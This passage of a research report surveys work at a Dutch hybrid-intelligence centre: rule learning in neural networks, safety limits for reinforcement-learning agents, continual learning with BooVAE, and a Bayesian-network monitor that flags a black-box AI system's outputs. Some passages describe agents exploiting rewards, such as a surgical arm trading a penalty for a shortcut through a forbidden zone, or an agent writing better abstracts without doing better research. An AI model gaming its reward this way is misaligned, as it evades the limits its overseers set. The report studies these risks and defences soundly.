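The case for Höpner's method is better when the knowledge is too new or too local to be in a language model's training data, such as a hospital's own entry for a new kind of forceps. Even then, the hospital might not need the method, because it could include the entry in a language model's prompt. The 2022 experiments do not show which would work better. When someone corrects a class, the agent may already have learned the wrong behaviour from the old one, and the experiments also do not show how quickly it would recover.

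Other kinds of structure are harder to get from a language model. A Utrecht University thesis, *Improving sample efficiency of reinforcement learning* (2026), includes a multi-agent method that automatically identifies which parts of a situation each agent can control. This helps the agents explore and work out whose actions earned a reward. General facts about the world are a poor substitute for this knowledge, which is specific to the task.

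### The rest of the thesis

In later projects, Höpner looked for knowledge in recordings and in the experience of other agents. People can easily record themselves steering a robot for an hour, but somebody then has to mark where each action begins and ends and describe it. In *Data Augmentation for Instruction Following Policies via Trajectory Segmentation*, Hoepner, Tiddi and van Hoof (2025) trained a model to do this from a small number of labelled examples. They also gave it bad examples, made by shifting, shortening or lengthening the good ones. The model then searched for the most probable way to cut each recording into actions.

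They tested the results by training agents to follow instructions. In a simple grid game, agents with 10% of the original labels completed 54.4% of tasks. Adding the model's segments raised this to 70.2%, while adding randomly cut segments reduced it to 5.3%. The thesis abstract describes the gain as comparable to having five times as much labelled data. The 2025 paper's figures are more modest. In the grid game, agents with five times as many labels completed 80.5% of tasks. With a simulated robot arm, adding the segments helped about as much as having slightly more than twice as many labels. The centre also helped fund this paper.

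In *Making Universal Policies Universal* (2025), Höpner, Kuric and van Hoof pooled data from agents with different sets of possible moves. One shared model generates the next few situations on the way to the goal, and a smaller model for each agent identifies which of that agent's moves would produce them. In the same grid game, pooling the data improved task completion by up to 42.20% over using data from a single agent.

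The last project looked for a reward for AI systems that do research. In *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research*, Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues (2025) found that a small model given only a paper's title and abstract predicted human review scores better than the language models they tested as reviewers. Its predictions still matched human reviewers' scores less closely than those scores matched each other. If the model were used as a reward, an agent could also learn to write better abstracts without doing better research.

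### Can a network recover a rule from examples?

Höpner supplied structure and measured whether it helped. In *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) instead used a known rule to generate examples and tested whether a neural network trained on them had learned the rule. The centre funded their work. Utrecht University's *Aligning designed and learning systems for responsible hybrid intelligence* describes the wider project as Responsible HI, but it also deals with how learning and explicit knowledge fit together.

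The first rule came from a 1993 study by Trevor Bench-Capon and concerned a fictional benefit for pensioners who visit their spouse in hospital. Applicants had to meet six conditions:

- They had reached pension age, which was 60 for women and 65 for men.
- They had paid at least four of their last five contributions.
- They were married to the patient.
- They were not absent from the UK.
- They had less than £3,000 in capital.
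- They lived less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient was staying there, or at least 50 miles away if the patient was an out-patient.

Each invented applicant had 12 relevant characteristics and 52 irrelevant ones. Steging and colleagues trained three sizes of network on up to 50,000 applicants, half of them eligible, and repeated the process 50 times. On ordinary test cases, the networks trained on the larger set were right 99.79% of the time.

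The researchers then tested the pension-age condition separately, using applicants who met all the other conditions, so only age and gender could affect the right answer. Steging and colleagues report in their summary of the experiments that accuracy fell to 63.24%. Rejecting every applicant would have scored 57.5%.

The networks had done well on the ordinary test because ineligible applicants failed about four of the six conditions on average, so a network could ignore two conditions and still classify almost 99% of cases correctly. Steging and colleagues therefore generated new training data in which each ineligible applicant failed exactly one condition. Accuracy rose to 97.66% on the pension-age test and fell only slightly, to 99.29%, on the ordinary test. The networks could also learn the age and distance conditions from the original kind of data when the rule contained only those two,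 so the conditions themselves were not too difficult to learn.

The same thing happened with a real law, Dutch tort law, under which a person must repair damage only if several conditions hold. One condition is that the act is imputable to that person, for example because they were at fault. Steging and colleagues described each case with ten yes-or-no facts, which gives 1,024 possible cases, and trained networks on samples that covered about 35% of them. The networks were right in 98 to 99% of ordinary test cases. But when an act was not imputable and all the other conditions held, the largest network's output averaged 0.875, where 1 means a duty to repair and the correct answer was 0.

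Steging and colleagues interpret this as an error in 87.5% of such cases. Their accuracy figure for the same network implies a lower rate, about 68%, so it was still wrong more often than right. The network probably saw too few examples of these cases in training. Of the 912 possible cases without a duty to repair, only 16 fail on imputability alone, so a training sample with 250 negative cases would contain four or five of them on average.

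Steging and colleagues recommend that experts write separate tests for the parts of a rule they know, and use the results to improve the training data. Höpner's test with unseen objects served a similar purpose, since it could distinguish an agent that had learned about clothing from one that had memorised shirts. Höpner changed the training method to encourage the first kind of learning, while Steging and colleagues changed the training examples. Their approach works only for conditions that somebody can state in advance. Real records are also messier than data generated from a perfect rule, and the University of Groningen's page *C.C. (Cor) Steging, MSc* lists a later paper on improving networks' reasoning with small, inconsistent and incomplete data.

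Neither approach guarantees that a network will follow a rule in every case. In May 2025 the centre advertised a doctoral position on this problem. The researcher would study how to configure neuro-symbolic systems so that they support hybrid intelligence "with guaranteed properties", including safety and efficient adaptability (Acar, 2025, *PhD Position on Neuro-symbolic AI in Hybrid Intelligence*). These two properties are difficult to combine because a guarantee about the system must still hold after the system learns something new.

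## Learning continually while staying within limits

A system that keeps learning can get worse as well as better. For example, a surgical microscope that learns from every operation might get better at following the surgeon but also learn to swing its arm too close to the patient because this saves time. The 2020 agenda described this as a tension between adaptivity and safety. That year, Utrecht University advertised a doctoral position in the centre on how people can trust that an adaptive system will not start violating constraints.

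### Three places to put a limit

In the 2020 talk on the agenda, van Harmelen said designers can put a safety limit for an RL agent in the reward ("preferably don't do this"), in a symbolic rule ("never do this") or in the exploration process ("don't try this"). Exploration means trying out actions to learn what they do. To illustrate all three options, suppose the microscope's arm has to stay at least 10 cm from the patient, and the agent earns points for giving the surgeon a clear view quickly.

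When the limit is part of the reward, the agent loses points whenever the arm enters the forbidden zone. This discourages entry but doesn't prevent it. If a shortcut through the zone earns 8 extra points and the penalty is 5, the agent still gains 3 points by taking it. A penalty of 100 would remove that gain. But if another shortcut also earns 8 extra points and leads into the zone only 5% of the time, the average penalty is 5 points, so the agent still gains by taking it. An agent that learns purely by trial and error also has to enter the zone before it can learn about the penalty.

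With a symbolic rule, a separate program works out where each movement would take the arm and blocks any that would end within 10 cm of the patient. The block keeps working whatever the agent learns, but it relies on correct measurements. If the camera misjudges the patient's position by 3 cm, the arm may come as close as 7 cm. The patient may also move towards the arm, so the designers need a second rule that makes the arm back away.

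A limit on exploration restricts what the agent may try while it is learning, for example to small variations on camera positions that surgeons have already used. This protects the patient when the agent knows least. It does not guarantee safe behaviour once the limit is removed, because a neural network can choose an unsafe movement in an unfamiliar situation. If the agent keeps learning during use, the hospital would have to keep the limit in place, and the agent might then never discover a better camera position outside the approved range.

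Limits can also slow learning. In *Learning to Behave*, a doctoral thesis that van Harmelen co-supervised, Den Hengst (2023) notes that safety constraints can make a task more complex and restrict exploration, so the agent needs more experience. Yet an agent that learns from less experience may also make fewer dangerous mistakes. Den Hengst also asks what formal language could express realistic constraints and still let domain experts check that they are correct.

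### How a generative model forgets

An adaptive system can also forget a limit it has learned. If the microscope learned only through penalties to keep its distance, training on a second surgeon's habits could overwrite what it learned. Training would not overwrite a separate rule, but much of what a system learns is too complex to write as rules.

In 2020 Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam advertised a doctoral position in the centre on continual learning and deep generative models, which learn to produce new examples that resemble their training data. Jakub Tomczak was to be the daily supervisor, with A.E. Eiben and Max Welling as the other supervisors. *Mapping the Invisible* (Kuzina, 2026) is almost certainly the resulting thesis, since the same three people supervised it and the centre funded Kuzina's doctoral research.

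The thesis includes a training method for continual learning, evidently BooVAE, that did not originate at the centre. According to Kuzina's CV, it dates from 2019, when Kuzina worked at the Skoltech institute in Moscow, and the full paper appeared at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2021. Tomczak is not an author of the paper, and its main text has no funding acknowledgement.

BooVAE is a way to train a variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two neural networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called a code, and the decoder turns a code back into an image. To make a new image, the model draws a code at random from a probability distribution called the prior and decodes it. Training maximises the average over all images of

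E[log p(x | z)] − KL[q(z | x) ‖ π(z)]

The first term is high when the decoder can reconstruct the image x from its code z. In the second term, q(z | x) is the distribution of codes that the encoder assigns to x, and π(z) is the prior. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is 0 when they are identical. The second term therefore keeps the codes close to the ones the model will draw later.

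Suppose the model trains on handwritten zeros and then on ones, without access to the zeros. The formula doesn't penalise it for getting worse at zeros. The usual prior is also a single bell-shaped distribution, so the codes for ones tend to move into the area that the zeros occupied. When the model later draws codes from that area, it produces mostly ones.

### BooVAE's growing prior

Kuzina, Egorov and Burnaev (2019), in *BooVAE*, let the prior grow with each task. The best prior for a given encoder is the average of its codes for all the training images, but calculating this average would require keeping the images. BooVAE approximates it with a few artificial images, called pseudo-inputs, that it learns for each task. Each pseudo-input adds one component to the prior, namely the range of codes that the encoder gives it. When a new class of images arrives, the method works as follows:

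1. It sets a target for the new prior by mixing the old prior with the codes of the new images, in proportion to the number of images. If the model has already learned two classes and the third is equally large, the old prior makes up two thirds of the target.
2. It learns a pseudo-input whose codes match the target but differ from what the prior already covers, and decides how much weight to give it.
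3. It trains the encoder and decoder on the new images. A penalty discourages them from changing how they encode the old pseudo-inputs and decode the old codes.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it reaches a maximum number of pseudo-inputs, and then removes the ones that have become irrelevant.

The name comes from boosting, which means adding simple parts one by one, each to make up for what the earlier ones miss. The larger prior ensures that the model still draws codes for the old classes, and the penalty in step 3 ensures that it decodes them correctly.

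Kuzina and colleagues trained models on three sets of small images, one class at a time. After the tenth class, they checked whether the models still produced all ten classes equally often. In the table, a score of 0 means the models did, and higher scores mean some classes had become rare or disappeared.

| Method | Digits | Letters | Clothes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | 2.26 | 1.95 | 2.24 |
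| Elastic weight consolidation | 2.22 | 1.94 | 2.24 |
| Variational continual learning | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| 15 random stored images per class | 2.09 | 1.22 | 2.03 |
| BooVAE, up to 15 pseudo-inputs per class | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

*Average over five training runs.*

Elastic weight consolidation and variational continual learning (VCL) both discourage changes to the network's weights. Kuzina and colleagues argue that this is a poor way to preserve behaviour, because how much the weights change is a poor predictor of how much the output changes. Their method, BooVAE, penalises changes in the output instead.

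BooVAE's advantage was less consistent on a second measure, which shows how well a model accounts for unseen test images from all ten classes (lower is again better). BooVAE beat VCL on clothes (250.6 against 268.6) and was about level with it on digits (124.5 against 125.7). On letters it did worse than VCL (261.4 against 242.2), and even storing random images gave a better score (233.7). Combining BooVAE with VCL improved the scores on all three sets, but the generated images were blurrier. Models with a separate encoder for each class did better still on letters (158.7), but they had about six times as many parameters and required the class of each test image as an input.

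The researchers also tested the methods on larger images, using photographs of celebrities with black, blond, brown and grey hair as four successive tasks. On a standard measure of image quality and variety, where lower is better, BooVAE scored 43.1 after the last task and the best competing method scored 47.4. Models with separate encoders scored about 75. Far fewer photographs showed people with grey hair, and a separate encoder could make less use of what the model had learned from the other faces.

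All of these tests used recorded images, with no users involved. Each new class arrived as a separate task, and what counted as a zero or a shirt never changed. A surgeon's preferences, however, may shift gradually, and when a new preference contradicts an old one, the system should stop acting on the old one. BooVAE cannot distinguish outdated knowledge from knowledge worth keeping, so it would preserve both.

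Kuzina's centre-funded work then turned to other weaknesses of generative models. *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC* (Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak, 2022) studies attacks that alter an image so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but make the encoder give it a completely different code. The defence leaves the trained model unchanged. It changes the code before anything else uses it, in a series of partly random steps that tend to produce codes that fit the image better.

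The defence made VAEs more robust on images of digits, clothes and faces, without reducing performance on unaltered images. Kuzina and colleagues also derived an upper bound on how far the corrected codes can be from those of the original image. The bound tightens with more correction steps and a more accurate encoder, but the part that depends on the attack is guaranteed to be negligible only for very small attacks. The method protects a model from hostile input but does not address harmful changes caused by the model's own learning.

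### Checking a system from outside

Utrecht University's project *Monitoring and constraining adaptive systems* dealt with harmful changes more directly. The plan was to build a separate monitoring system with two parts. One would contain the constraints in a form that people could read and change, for instance after a new law. The other would learn to predict the adaptive system's behaviour. The monitor would warn people about violations, preferably in advance, and either they or the monitor would then correct the system.

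Annet Onnes, the doctoral researcher on the project, began with systems that are accurate in general but may not suit a particular workplace. *Monitoring AI systems* (Onnes, 2022) gives the example of an AI system that recommends treatments after training on data from several hospitals, but is used in a hospital with its own protocols. A monitor compares each recommendation with these local expectations and flags the ones that do not fit. People still decide what the expectations should be.

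Onnes, Dastani and Renooij (2023), in *Bayesian Network Conflict Detection for Normative Monitoring of Black-Box Systems*, proposed writing the expectations as a Bayesian network. This is a diagram of variables, such as symptoms, age and diagnosis, with arrows and probabilities that show how they depend on each other. Experts can build one by hand and inspect every part of it, and the monitor needs to see only the AI system's inputs and outputs. The researchers measured the conflict between an input i, such as a patient's symptoms, and the system's output o as

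IOconfl(o, i) = log [P(o) · P(i) / P(o and i)] = log [P(o) / P(o | i)]

All the probabilities come from the Bayesian network and apply to the current context, such as the patient's age. P(o) is the probability of the output given only this context, and P(o | i) is its probability given the symptoms as well. The result is positive if the symptoms make the output less likely. At first, the researchers used 0 as the threshold for a warning.

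That threshold can give odd results. Suppose there are four possible treatments, and the network gives these probabilities for two of them:

| Recommended treatment | P(o) | P(o given i) | Conflict | Warning at threshold 0? | Warning at new threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 30% | 0.69 | yes | no |
| B | 10% | 20% | −0.69 | no | yes |

*Hypothetical numbers.*

With a threshold of 0, the monitor warns about treatment A, even though A suits this patient better than B. *Normative Monitoring Using Bayesian Networks* (Onnes, Dastani and Renooij, 2023) therefore introduced a threshold that changes with the context, log(r · P(o)), where r is the number of possible outputs. P(o) appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so the monitor gives a warning whenever P(o | i) is below 1/r. With four treatments the limit is 25%, so the monitor warns about B but not A.

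They tested this in a simulation based on an existing Bayesian network for diagnosing heart disease in babies, which experts at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London had helped to build. The full network served as the monitor. The AI system was a reduced version that received four findings, such as an X-ray report, but not the baby's age or whether the baby had been short of oxygen at birth. The researchers combined all 40 possible sets of findings with six combinations of age and oxygen shortage, which gave 240 cases.

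An older conflict measure, which also counts conflicts among the findings themselves, flagged 28 cases. The new measure flagged 12 with a threshold of 0 and 5 with the changing threshold. In one example, the AI system diagnosed Fallot, a heart defect. The older measure flagged this diagnosis in all six contexts, and the new measure with a threshold of 0 flagged it in none. With the changing threshold, the monitor flagged it only for the youngest babies who had been short of oxygen at birth.

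The monitor can therefore respond to information that the AI system lacks. Onnes and colleagues had no correct answers to check the warnings against, so they could not tell which were justified, and fewer warnings are not necessarily better. Both networks came from the same source, so they disagreed only because of the missing context. In a real hospital, they might also disagree because one of them was wrong.

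The simulated AI system never learned anything new, so the experiment did not test whether the monitor can detect a system drifting out of bounds. A hospital could try to detect drift by counting the monitor's warnings and investigating any increase. Onnes discusses learning systems only as a direction for further research. If a system trains on its own recent outputs, its model keeps changing, so a check before deployment soon becomes outdated and monitoring during use becomes more valuable.

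The project ended in September 2025. Utrecht University's *A.T. (Annet) Onnes MSc* describes its aim as checking whether AI systems stay within constraints, and no longer mentions predicting violations or steering systems back. Those parts of the 2020 plan remain proposals, as does a trial with medical experts on realistic tasks. The monitor only gives warnings, so a hospital that wanted a firm limit would have to block every flagged recommendation, including any that were correct.

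### Reinforcement learning for patients

Medical guidelines can provide limits for an AI system that helps choose treatments. Den Hengst points out that instructions between people, including medical guidelines, are usually incomplete. For example, a guideline might set a maximum volume of air per breath for a patient on a ventilator without specifying the best setting below it. Designers could make the maximum a fixed rule and let an RL agent learn from data which setting below it works best.

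Den Hengst worked on ventilation during a doctorate at VU Amsterdam and the bank ING, before joining the centre as a postdoc. The work, published in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* in 2023, used recorded patient data to study RL informed by guidelines for ventilating intensive care patients. *Guideline informed reinforcement learning for mechanical ventilation in critical care* (2024), a short version of the study, cites work on off-policy evaluation, which uses records of past decisions to estimate what would have happened under a different policy. This avoids experimenting on patients, but the estimates become unreliable when the new policy calls for choices that doctors rarely made.

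Den Hengst describes the postdoc as work on RL for patient-centred decisions, with Annette ten Teije at VU Amsterdam and Herke van Hoof at the University of Amsterdam. Den Hengst's publication list, which runs to 2024, includes no study on this subject from the postdoc. The only 2024 paper listed is about recognising what users are asking for and requesting clarification.

Den Hengst also co-wrote a later paper on the SHARPIE platform, *Towards an Experimentation Platform for Hybrid Human-AI Sequential Decision-Making* (Aydın, Godin-Dubois and colleagues, 2025). Researchers could use SHARPIE to test how people respond to an agent's treatment advice in simulated cases, before any patient depends on the advice.
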